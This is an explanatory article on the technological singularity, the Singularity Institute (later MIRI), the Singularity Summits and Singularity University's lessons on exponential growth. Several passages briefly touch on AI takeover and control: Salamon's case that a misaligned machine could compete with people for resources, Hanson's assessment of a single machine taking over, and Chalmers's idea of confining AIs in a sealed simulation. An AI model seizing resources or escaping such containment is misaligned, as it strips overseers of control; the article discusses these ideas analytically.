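# Singularity University, the Singularity Summits and their forecasts of exponential technological change

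## The organisations and what they mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines smarter than people make change so fast or so strange that today's forecasts no longer hold. For decades the idea was confined to a few mathematicians and science fiction. After 2000, organisations formed around it: a small research institute in the United States, a yearly public conference, a training company for executives and a paid membership club. Through them, students, managers and investors have heard that technology improves exponentially and that machine intelligence will soon pass human intelligence.

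The same few people appear repeatedly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence (AI), founded the institute. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argued for the idea in popular books and started the training company with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions. They do not all mean the same thing by "singularity", so a forecast can look well supported under one meaning but like guesswork under another.

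### Where the word comes from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, brought the term into use in a 1983 magazine article. He set out the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It could be a computer, a network that "wakes up", a person very closely joined with a machine, or a biologically improved human. Vinge thought that the best comparison for the speed of progress driven by such a mind was the rise of humans among the animals. He called this the singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded".

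Vinge credited two forerunners. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism Vinge wanted. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the twentieth century ended. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He also guessed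 that it would run on vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the AI systems of 2026.

Kurzweil popularised the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005, Kurzweil Library), defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil emphasises the pace of change and expects people to become part machine. Vinge instead considered superhuman intellect essential, and wrote that without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches. Kurzweil expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s and the singularity to arrive in 2045, a date reported in newspaper articles such as the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*.

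### Three claims under one word

By 2009 the word had many more senses than these. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine, including a crisis of complexity and a literally infinite rate of progress, which hardly anyone defends. Sandberg found three main groupings, close to the three schools Yudkowsky had described in a 2007 post for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky attributed a modest core claim and a strong claim to each school.

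*Accelerating change* is the view that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of this view holds that the acceleration follows curves smooth enough to predict when new inventions, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil first among its advocates.

The *intelligence explosion* is the loop Good described. Its strong form uses an analogy with nuclear physics. If each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process goes critical and intelligence rises until physical limits stop it. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop that needs only better AI software, a slower one that also needs better chip technology, and a still slower one that also needs AI to improve chip production.

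Vinge's *event horizon* claim is that progress so far has come from human brains, and that a mind beyond ours would make a future different in kind. The strong form holds that such a future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could predict its moves could play chess as well as it did.

None of these implies another. Computers could keep getting cheaper at a steady rate for a century while people did all the designing, which would be accelerating change without an explosion. In a small model of Sandberg's, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line, a + bt. Machines eventually pass the human level and keep improving, though nothing in the model accelerates. People might well be astonished, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below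 it. A horizon requires only one mind much cleverer than ours, even if that mind never improves itself.

The core claims support each other, which is probably why speakers conflate them so easily, but the strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This forecast contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the intelligence explosion, under which progress after that point should be faster than the old trend.

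Kurzweil does something very similar. He puts the singularity at 2045, then says that by 2100 the machine part of human thought will outstrip the unaided brain by a factor of "trillions of trillions". Kurzweil (2001) answered the objection in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, arguing that humans can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and in the 2005 chapter he calls looking past the horizon difficult, "although not impossible". The reply is consistent, but it gives up the stronger claim that nothing past the horizon can be foreseen. It keeps only the warning that the far side is hard to see, which ought to make a forecaster less precise about 2100.

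Vinge is in a better position because he forecast a date for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which is on the near side of the horizon. He based the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware up to that point, and admitted that he had only analogies for what comes afterwards. A forecaster who accepts the horizon can therefore date the arrival, but has very little basis for a timetable of the decades that follow or for an investor's estimate of what those decades will be worth.

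### Doubling, levelling off and what a dollar buys

Nearly every forecast from these organisations leans on exponential growth, that is, growth by a constant percentage per period. A quantity that grows this way doubles at regular intervals:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here x₀ is the starting amount, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time. One of Kurzweil's favourite illustrations is a lake with lily pads. Suppose the pads cover 1/128 of the water, a little under 1 per cent, and double every three days. After 18 days they have doubled six times and cover half the lake. After 21 days they cover all of it. An owner who judged by the first week would have seen almost no change. Kurzweil thinks most people judge technology the same way, projecting the recent pace forward in a straight line.

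On day 24 the formula gives twice as many lily pads as the lake can hold. Growth that meets a ceiling follows an S-curve, also called a logistic curve. The speed of growth at any moment depends on how much there is already and how much room is left. While there is plenty of room, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. It is steepest halfway up, then flattens out under the ceiling. Early measurements fit both curves about equally well, so a long record of doublings cannot by itself rule out a ceiling just ahead. It is less clear whether technology as a whole has a ceiling. Sandberg allows that there may be only a finite stock of useful facts to discover, in which case knowledge would level off too, but he points out that the known physical limits on storing information are extremely high.

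Kurzweil most likes to plot price-performance, the amount of a technical capacity that one dollar buys. For computers this usually means calculations per second per dollar, or per thousand dollars. Price-performance doubles when the same money buys twice as many calculations per second, whether the machines have become faster or cheaper. Kurzweil prefers this measure to a count of transistors because it includes every kind of improvement in computer design. He relies heavily on such data to support his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and so speeds up across successive technologies.

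An exponential curve never reaches a climax, because each doubling is like the one before. The position of the "knee", where the line seems to shoot upward, depends on the graph's scale. Kurzweil accepts that the growth rates stay finite throughout.

An explosion in the strict sense, unlike exponential growth, reaches infinity in a finite time. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a calculation that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Physical limits would stop this well before then, as Chalmers says, and Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate of 2021 that went with the argument. Sandberg discusses the same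 contrast using an equation in which knowledge X grows at the rate g·X^φ. X grows exponentially and stays finite if φ is exactly 1, but reaches infinity on a finite date if φ is even slightly greater.

A smooth curve has no natural breaking point, so a singularity based on accelerating change needs some other basis for its date. Kurzweil's choice of 2045 may be largely a matter of taste, even if his curve is sound. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He estimates the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He projects that the world will manufacture at least that much new computing capacity each year in the early 2030s, and a billion times as much each year in the mid-2040s. He picks the later date because he thinks the earlier expansion would not be profound enough. AI Impacts found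 it unclear why the threshold should be a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and why matching that capacity would not already be disruptive.

Chalmers objected more broadly to extrapolating from hardware, because he thought the bottleneck was software. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. His remark about algorithms is less convincing now that large neural networks do much of what people then thought was far off. His objection to extrapolating from hardware still holds, because a price series for computing shows only when a given amount of calculation becomes affordable, and the claim that a mind will come with it needs a separate argument. Kurzweil himself calls the hardware necessary but not sufficient.

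### From an institute to a club

Yudkowsky founded the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within a few years he had come to think that such a machine could be a catastrophe if built carelessly, and the institute changed direction. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, states the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute publishes mostly theoretical research. In 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference that it repeated every year until 2012 and then sold to Singularity University. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

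Kurzweil announced Singularity University at a TED talk in 2009, with Diamandis as co-founder and first chairman. It began as a non-profit with a ten-week summer programme for people who wanted to apply technology to global problems, sponsored by companies such as Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech. It has never had accreditation. A for-profit company took over the name in 2013, and it sells consultancy and five-day courses for executives and runs a business incubator. Diamandis also founded Abundance360 in 2013, an invitation-only programme for entrepreneurs and investors that is now part of Singularity University and holds a yearly gathering called the Abundance Summit. Neither the company nor Abundance360 offers research.

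The institute and the university both use the word "singularity" and share a conference, but they disagree about how people should prepare for what it describes. Singularity University teaches leaders to use fast-improving technologies on large human problems and treats those technologies mainly as an opportunity, while the institute treats advanced AI as a danger. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is more or less the institute's whole subject, but Kurzweil's chapter in the Kurzweil Library quotes the passage without it. The omission is only weak evidence of the difference, because Sandberg and Chalmers cut the quotation at the same place, and Kurzweil does say that the singularity will also amplify people's power to act on destructive inclinations.

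Accelerating change and an intelligence explosion also need different kinds of support. People who teach accelerating change can point to measured trends, but they must then show that the trends will last and lead to the promised result. Those who warn of an intelligence explosion must rely much more on argument, because there is no past case to measure. Both groups have given dates, or at least decades, to audiences who could not check them.

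## The Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

One of those audiences met once a year at the Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute held the first at Stanford University in 2006, with help from Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and later ones in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to sell tickets and look for sponsors. For *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor examined the institute's tax filings and found that the 2007 meeting had cost about $100,000, that income later kept pace with rising costs, and that the event first made a surplus in 2010. According to the same account, the free recordings reached hundreds of thousands of people.

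The 2009 New York meeting is the easiest to judge because its full programme survives and many attendees wrote about it afterwards.

### New York, October 2009

More than 800 people attended the Summit at the 92nd Street Y in Manhattan on 3 and 4 October. Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence*, for Forbes, that a weekend ticket cost $498. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, told the blog Weird Things (2009) that attendees got 20 per cent off for each non-student they referred, so five referrals made the ticket free. The audience included programmers, academics and investors. Two hedge fund managers from London told Myers that they had flown in because the singularity mattered to their long-term investments.

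The institute's staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that the Summit brought in slightly more than it cost, while the institute as a whole spent about $500,000 a year. Conference income still mattered to an organisation of that size. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the tax filings, puts programme income, mostly from the Summit, at $158,891 in 2010 and $282,134 in 2011. The 2011 figure was about 30 per cent of all revenue. Ticket buyers could easily have misunderstood where their money went. In an announcement of the 2010 meeting carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, the organisers called the ticket a tax-deductible donation and said that almost all of it would support research and academic work. If the event made only a small surplus, sponsors would have had to pay nearly all its costs for that to be true.

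In its press release the Singularity Institute (2009) promised talks by researchers, a chance to network with business leaders, and experts on forecasting, venture capital, consciousness and life extension. Vassar said in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) that the meeting would widen its range of subjects to include quantum computing, brain–machine interfaces and the future of the scientific method. A notice on the institute's discussion site Less Wrong, *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* (2009), told readers it was worth attending because the organisers were trying to raise the intellectual level. The press release listed Philip Tetlock as a speaker, but his name does not appear on the final programme. He had written a well-known book on how accurate experts' political forecasts are, and might have raised the level considerably.

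Andy Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* reproduces that programme, which has 29 items. Five came from people arguing directly for a singularity or for taking it seriously as a danger. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, opened with the case for an intelligence explosion. She argued that machines would surpass people, that nobody could control the explosion once it began, and that a machine with different goals might compete with people for resources. She concluded that engineers should build the right goals into AI from the start. Yudkowsky spoke on how biased thinking leads people to mishandle giant risks. Kurzweil spoke once on exponential growth in information technology and once on his critics.

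Salamon also closed the weekend, with a back-of-the-envelope calculation. She put the risk from AI at 7 per cent and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal often critical of new technology, guessed that the 7 per cent was the chance of the world ending. On that reading, the expected loss is 0.07 × 7 billion, or 490 million lives. Salamon then calculated a dollar value and concluded that people should think very hard about the singularity and fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. Multiplying a probability by a loss is a sound method, but the result is only as reliable as the 7 per cent estimate. A listener who thought the risk was a thousand times smaller would get 490,000 lives, which is still a lot but puts AI in competition with many ordinary causes.

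A few other speakers described ways of making a mind. Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene wanted to scan a human brain and run it as software (whole brain emulation). Itamar Arel and Ben Goertzel were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. About half the programme was ordinary research on DNA as a building material, switching brain cells on and off with light, the long rise in IQ scores, and breeding flies for long life. Brad Templeton's talk on self-driving cars was one of the crowd's favourites.

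Some speakers gave dates. Sandberg thought brain emulation was about 20 years away. Arel thought AGI might come in ten, but most of the audience disagreed when he asked for a show of hands, and AGI had not arrived by the end of 2019. At the previous year's Summit, Dharmendra Modha of IBM had expected to simulate an entire human brain at full speed by 2018, which did not happen either.

### What people made of it

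Admirers and critics agreed on more than one might expect. David Orban, writing for Singularity Hub, called the weekend a resounding success. In *Singularity Summit 2009*, written for Discover magazine, Khan (2009) went through the talks one by one and enjoyed several, above all Jürgen Schmidhuber's on data compression as the principle behind curiosity and humour. His entire note on one of Kurzweil's talks was a joke equation in which Kurzweil, given any input, returns the law of accelerating returns. Khan went mostly to socialise, and expected to get more from the people he had met in bars than from the lectures.

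The reporter for The New Atlantis found the content underwhelming because most talks were too technical and too short to persuade anyone. Many speakers seemed to be repeating lectures they had given elsewhere, with a few lines about the singularity added at the beginning and end, which the reporter had already complained about after the first day. The reporter's larger criticism was that the organisers had used the format of a scientific conference for what was really a movement. People had come to meet their heroes and talk about a shared cause, but they got slides, few chances to ask questions and a closing panel about personalities. Khan's account somewhat supports this criticism, though he did not mind. Both missed Béla Nagy's early-morning comparison of technology forecasts, Khan because he had slept four hours and the reporter because the morning's first talks looked peripheral.

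Kurzweil drew the most excitement. Stuart Fox of Popular Science described a standing ovation, while The New Atlantis reported that people tried and failed to start one on the first day. Fox thought Kurzweil's ideas had some merit but doubted his timetable. He drew a comparison with the Human Genome Project, after which living things turned out to be much more complicated than a list of genes. He expected brains to prove equally intricate, and each complication to delay the singularity further. This is a good objection to forecasts of brain emulation, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. It is much weaker against forecasts of machine intelligence in general, because the engineers who built the AI systems of 2026 did not have to understand the brain first.

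The views of Ariel Rabkin, a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had stayed away, have held up less well as AI has progressed. He told Myers that human-comparable AI was nowhere close and that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. Few computer scientists could say either thing now. This does not weaken the complaints about the conference itself, because a forecast can turn out well even if the audience never heard a good reason to believe it.

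### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was on the programme and complained about it before the event in the Overcoming Bias post *Singularity PR Dupes?*. The organisers had described the Summit as the world's leading dialogue on the singularity, with sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Hanson wrote that most of the claims associated with the word are controversial, and that perhaps most people find them silly or crazy. By his reading of the programme, the distinguished guests would give their usual talks and a few people would describe their attempts to build general machine intelligence. Only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Salamon would directly address the disputed claims, all in favour. As far as Hanson could tell, only he would argue against them, and then only on some points and almost in passing.

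Hanson suspected that the organisers were borrowing credibility from their eminent guests. The presence of these guests makes an audience think better of startling claims by a few other speakers, even when the guests have not discussed those claims. The organisers may even get credit for holding a debate. Hanson asked how common and how fair this was, and how many of the guests agreed with the theme of the event. He spoke anyway, on how society identifies experts.

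He was far from rejecting everything. He listed eight claims that go with the word "singularity" and gave his own view of them:

| Claim | Hanson's view in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Progress is accelerating rapidly across many technologies | Rejected: neither the economy nor technology as a whole has sped up much lately |
| Smarter-than-human machines are likely in a few decades | Accepted, but in roughly half a century to two centuries, and probably after brain emulations |
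| They will bring dramatic and rapid social change | Accepted |
| Nobody can foresee that change | Rejected: social science can and should be used to foresee it |
| One machine, or a small group of them, will probably take over everything | Rejected as extremely unlikely |
| Its values will then decide everything, yet could turn into anything as it modifies itself | Partly accepted: the values of the distant future are hard to constrain, but a sudden loss of control by this route is very unlikely |
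| So everything depends on giving machines stable values that people like | Some people should work on it, but most futurists should study likelier scenarios |
| Nobody should build such machines before knowing how to do this | No direct answer |

Hanson rejected the takeover because it runs against most experience of how economies and inventions develop, though he allowed that a few powerful insights could conceivably put one team far ahead. He has kept to the broad outline of his forecast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a critic, quotes a later statement in which he expects the world economy to enter a transition some time in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. That is a bigger change than many enthusiasts predict. His expectation that emulated brains would lead the way has aged worst, since trained neural networks have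 advanced so much further, and his timetable now also looks slow.

In his reading of the programme, Hanson had missed Chalmers, who did address the main question. Chalmers proposed breeding intelligent programs inside a sealed simulated world, where people could control what went in and keep the programs from learning about their makers. Once these programs were as clever as people, they would make cleverer ones, and people would then have to merge with them, live beside them as a lesser form of life, or switch them off. The New Atlantis's reporter thought this the best talk of the first day because it dealt directly with whether a singularity would happen.

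Hanson also could not have known how gloomy Thiel would be. Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, told the audience to compare the world with the science fiction of the 1950s and notice how little had changed, and he cited the stagnation of American median wages since 1973. This was an argument against accelerating change, though Thiel still called the singularity the most important economic question. Otherwise Hanson was about right. The critics' case had its own slot on the second day, but Kurzweil presented it, and The New Atlantis's reporter found that his talk was mostly replies taken from his book.

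One reader on Overcoming Bias largely conceded Hanson's criticism. The reader wrote that the organisers were skilfully attracting high-status people, partly to bring the whole field more standing, money and attention. Hanson worked in that field, the reader added, so he was getting a benefit for nothing and might show some appreciation. This is a reasonable defence of the institute, and the Summit did attract important people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor, valued it as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas, according to the transcript in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was not persuaded that the institute was a good place to donate, but in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) he said that he would attend and encouraged others to do the same. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders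 of the AI company DeepMind, whose meeting with Thiel is part of the Summit's influence.

But the reply doesn't help audience members decide whether to believe the claims. They know that a famous person took part, but not what that person thinks. Whether raising a field's status is a public service depends on whether its claims are sound, and a programme with almost no opponents is a poor way to test them.

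The objection applies more to the 2009 summit than to the series as a whole. The 2006 speakers included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted Kurzweil's account, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who had written a book against re-engineering human beings. In 2007 the organisers gave the keynote to Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, recounts that Brooks preferred to think of the singularity as a period in which computing gradually spreads through human life, rather than as an event. Brooks thought a powerful AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as someone was to accidentally build a 747 in the back yard, and he suggested that people might not be clever enough to build such an AI on purpose.

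The clearest exchange came in 2008, when the science journalist John Horgan listed fields where progress had been flat: nuclear fusion, infectious disease, cancer, gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness. He also accused the singularity's advocates of using religious language. Kurzweil replied from the stage that not every technology grows exponentially, but that those which become information technologies do, and that medicine was becoming one. He thereby conceded Horgan's examples and moved the argument to what counts as an information technology. In an admiring report, *The Singularity will go mainstream*, Wood (2008) judged Kurzweil's evidence good. Wood predicted that a long-term business plan without a section on the singularity would soon be a sign of incompetence, which would have been close to right if he had said AI instead.

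One or two sceptics among some twenty speakers did not make for a balanced debate, but their presence shows that the organisers were willing to pay for an event where people contradicted them. Hanson returned in 2012. That year's summit also again included eminent guests from other fields, such as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the animal scientist Temple Grandin, both of whom the institute named in its list of accomplishments for the year.

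### The sale to Singularity University

The 2012 meeting was the last the institute held as the Summit's owner. Stuart Armstrong presented a study of past AI predictions there. A two-day ticket cost $635, and MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) warned that the price would soon rise. In late 2011, Singularity University had offered to buy the Summit, and the deal closed in December 2012.

Outsiders had long been unsure who the Summit belonged to. When the Weird Things blogger treated it as part of Kurzweil's business, Vassar objected that the institute ran the event. The blogger replied that Vassar could hardly treat Kurzweil as just another speaker, because he sat on the institute's board and appeared in all the advertising. The confusion remained when Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase. Its announcement named the institute as the Summit's founder in the opening sentence,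 but Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders near the bottom.

Singularity University wanted a known conference and a clear claim to the word "singularity", so it acquired the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. It planned to expand the Summit's programme to match its own courses, which had one track for AI and robotics and others for energy, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. Rob Nail, its chief executive, expected the Summit to add to the university's teaching material and international network. The expanded programme took the event further from the institute's original subject. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, acknowledged this, remarking that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000.

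The institute wanted money for research. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser compared Vassar's achievement in building up the Summit to a company founder's successful exit. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for researchers on Friendly AI, the institute's name for advanced AI designed to be safe and beneficial, rather than into daily running costs. The two sides also agreed that the institute would help produce the Summit in some later years.

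Neither side's announcement gave a price. The tax filings show $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, and nothing in the two years before. The dates fit payment for the Summit in two instalments, but this is only a guess because the figures do not identify the assets.

The institute described the sale as part of a change of purpose. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), it had spent twelve years mostly on movement-building, using the Summit, Less Wrong and other programmes to gather supporters and possible researchers. It now had enough of both to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It had also handed its training in rational thinking to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

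The same statement appears in MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal that is likely to be somewhat optimistic. Some evidence supports the statement. The institute reported more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all its earlier years together, though the date of some had slipped into 2013. In November 2012 four people spent a week on one mathematical problem in Friendly AI and made progress that they estimated was worth one to three papers. The filings confirm that the institute left the conference business. Programme income fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013, and total spending fell by almost half while donations rose. The filings do not show how much of the remaining money went on research.

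The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. The sale to Singularity University required a new name, because people were bound to confuse two organisations with "Singularity" in their names. MIRI gave a further reason for choosing such a plain name. Researchers had told it that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and that university laboratories tend to have general names for good reason. In 2009, a commenter under Hanson's post had urged everyone involved to drop the word "Singularity".

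## What Singularity University teaches

Singularity University had been running courses for more than three years when it bought the Summit. About 40 students attended the first course in the summer of 2009, living in dormitories on NASA's Ames campus in Silicon Valley. It cost $25,000 for nine weeks, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, a blog post from the week of the launch. A Popular Science reporter thought the place sounded a little like a cult and visited it for *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009). One staff member suggested, only half joking, that nanobots might mend the reporter's cut finger, but the reporter found the students strikingly sane.

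Far more people have since taken the Executive Program, a five-day course that also began in 2009. Todd Eklof, a minister from Spokane, spent a week at Singularity University with more than 90 executives from 34 countries. *The Singularity and Me* (Eklof, 2018) lists lectures on AI, rewriting DNA, the microbiome, brain implants and self-driving cars, and compares the trip to a pilgrimage. In MediaPost's *The Exponential Revolution Is Coming To Get You*, another attendee reported having "swallowed the red pill of reality" after four and a half days.

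### Thirty steps

The first lesson is the difference between linear and exponential growth. Thirty steps of one metre cover 30 metres, but one metre doubled thirty times is 1,073,741,824 metres, enough to go round the Earth 26 times. A participant's testimonial for SingularityU Canada (2017) repeats both distances. As with Kurzweil's lily pads, most of the growth comes at the very end. After twenty doublings, the distance is still less than a thousandth of the final figure.

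Speakers then give examples of technologies that seem to behave this way, usually the falling costs of computer chips, gene sequencing and solar panels. According to DW's *Hyping the future* (2018), a report on Singularity University's yearly event in Berlin, the main message was that versions of Moore's law apply to many technologies at once, including 3D printing, robots and the manipulation of DNA. On this view, managers should ask what a competitor could build when all these technologies keep doubling in power per dollar. In an interview with the news site Rappler, Rob Nail, then the chief executive, extended the exponential curve for solar power by about 19 years, to a point where the sun could supply the whole planet and energy would be "virtually free".

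Diamandis turned the pattern into six stages, the "six Ds", which are still part of the opening session in 2026. A technology becomes, in turn, digitised, deceptive, disruptive, demonetised, dematerialised and democratised. Photography fits the scheme well. Cameras began to store pictures as data, but the first digital pictures were so poor that early doublings in resolution hardly mattered, which is the deceptive stage. Then they became good enough to destroy most of the market for film. An extra picture cost nothing, the camera shrank into the phone, and billions of people could carry one.

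The six Ds work much better in hindsight. A technology in its deceptive stage looks as disappointing as one that will never succeed, and the scheme includes no test for telling them apart. At the Berlin event, the entrepreneur Andre Wegner, who taught digital manufacturing at Singularity University, described customers scanning their feet at home and receiving printed shoes within hours. DW's reporter concluded that people would soon stop trying on shoes in shops. Eight years later, shoe shops still exist, but an optimist can say that printed shoes are still in the deceptive stage, and could keep saying so for decades.

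To sell its October 2026 programme, Singularity University promises 20,000 years of technological progress in the next 100, a claim that Kurzweil made about the twenty-first century in 2001. This figure is roughly what you get if the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten years at twice today's rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years' worth of progress at today's rate. Engineers can measure a year's improvement in chips, but the claim depends on a year's progress in technology as a whole, which has no agreed measure.

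### A week in Mountain View

Participants also have to apply the lesson. *Meet the people who are building our future* (2012), in the Mail & Guardian, describes Diamandis setting the task one morning in April 2012. Everyone was to choose one of humanity's "grand challenges", such as the lack of clean drinking water, and think of an idea that could improve a billion lives. At a summit in 2017, GLOBIS Insights reported, Diamandis explained a "moonshot" as aiming to go ten times bigger. The exercise pushes people to think beyond small improvements to what they already do, which is probably good for managers occasionally, but a morning may not be enough to find out why a billion people lack clean water.

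The 2026 exercises are more modest. In one, the futures wheel, participants write a trend in the middle of a page, put its direct effects around it, and add the effects of those effects. In another, they build a simple AI system and work out why it does not do what they intended. The last day includes a session called "The Monday Problem", about what to do back at the office.

Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* lists the price as $15,900, excluding travel and hotel. Up to 120 people attend the five-day program at a hotel in Mountain View, California, where sessions run from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. The fee works out to $3,180 a day, compared with about $400 a day for the 2009 summer course, which included dormitory housing. The company compares the fee to the price of a week of executive education at Harvard or Wharton.

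Most people who attend are senior and control a good deal of money. Of those who have attended since 2020, 45 per cent held a top executive post and another 34 per cent were vice-presidents or directors. About a third came from Europe, 27 per cent from Latin America and a fifth from the United States and Canada. Finance was the largest industry, at 21 per cent, and 13 per cent worked in government.

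Singularity University also reports that more than 92 per cent of attendees felt a positive effect on their personal or professional development, and that more than 80 per cent could apply what they learned. These figures suggest that customers are happy, but they provide little evidence of whether the forecasts were any good. To find that out, someone would have to go back to a class years later.

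The teachers are another attraction. Hagel and Brown (2013), in *When the professor works at Google*, praised Singularity University for relying on part-time faculty who did most of their work elsewhere. The university brought in 160 guest lecturers a year, and the part-time core faculty reviewed each lecture every few months. In some subjects up to 85 per cent of the material changed within a year. This is an advantage over a textbook in fast-moving fields, but lecturers may drop a forecast from their slides long before it can be checked, which leaves them and the next class little chance to learn from it.

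### The case for the lesson

There is good evidence that educated people get compound growth badly wrong when they judge it by intuition. Psychologists and economists call this exponential growth bias. Managers may have it too, even those in finance, who seem especially likely to know about compound growth already.

On 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, took part in an online experiment. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked them to imagine a country with 974 infections. Each student received one of four versions of the problem at random. The versions gave the speed of the disease as either a daily growth rate or a doubling time, and students had to estimate either the number of cases after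 30 days or how long the country would take to reach a million. They had to answer without a calculator, and received the same fee however well they did.

At 26 per cent growth a day, 974 cases become about a million in 30 days. Half the students who saw the growth rate guessed 15,000 or fewer, and 90 per cent guessed too low. If cases had instead risen by 253 every day, as they did on the first day, the total would have been about 8,600, so the typical guess was much closer to linear growth than to the correct answer.

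Students guessed much higher when Schonger and Sele described the same growth rate as cases doubling every three days. The median guess rose to 256,000, and the share who guessed too low fell to 67 per cent. When they asked students how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was the correct 30 days with either wording.

These results favour the way Singularity University teaches, because its opening example uses doublings rather than percentages, which is the wording that helped. Underestimating exponential growth also seems to matter outside the classroom. *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020) found that the more people underestimated the spread, the more optimistic they tended to be about the economy and the more they tended to put into a risky investment. A chief executive who underestimates the growth of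 a competitor's technology could lose a company.

Knowing about the bias does not cure it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports that among students who saw growth rates, 83 per cent expected most others to guess too low and 90 per cent guessed too low themselves. At least seven in ten therefore expected the mistake in others and made it anyway. Teaching brought a partial improvement in some earlier studies and almost none in others. Singularity University promises to "re-calibrate" its customers' intuition, but a lecture may not be enough for that.

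People can also guess too high. When the imaginary disease doubled only every eight days, the right answer after a month was about 13,000 cases, and the median guess of students who saw the doubling time was 15,000. A course that teaches people to raise all their estimates would have made these students' guesses less accurate. The question also gave every student the growth rate or the doubling time, whereas an executive has to find it and judge whether it will last.

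### What doubles, and for how long

Nobody can learn from the arithmetic of thirty doublings which things double. It also leaves out the time they take, which for a business is nearly everything:

| Improvement | Gain after ten years | Time needed for thirty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1,024 times | 30 years |
| Doubles every two years | 32 times | 60 years |
| Doubles every 2.4 years | 18 times | 72 years |
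| Grows 10 per cent a year | 2.6 times | 218 years |

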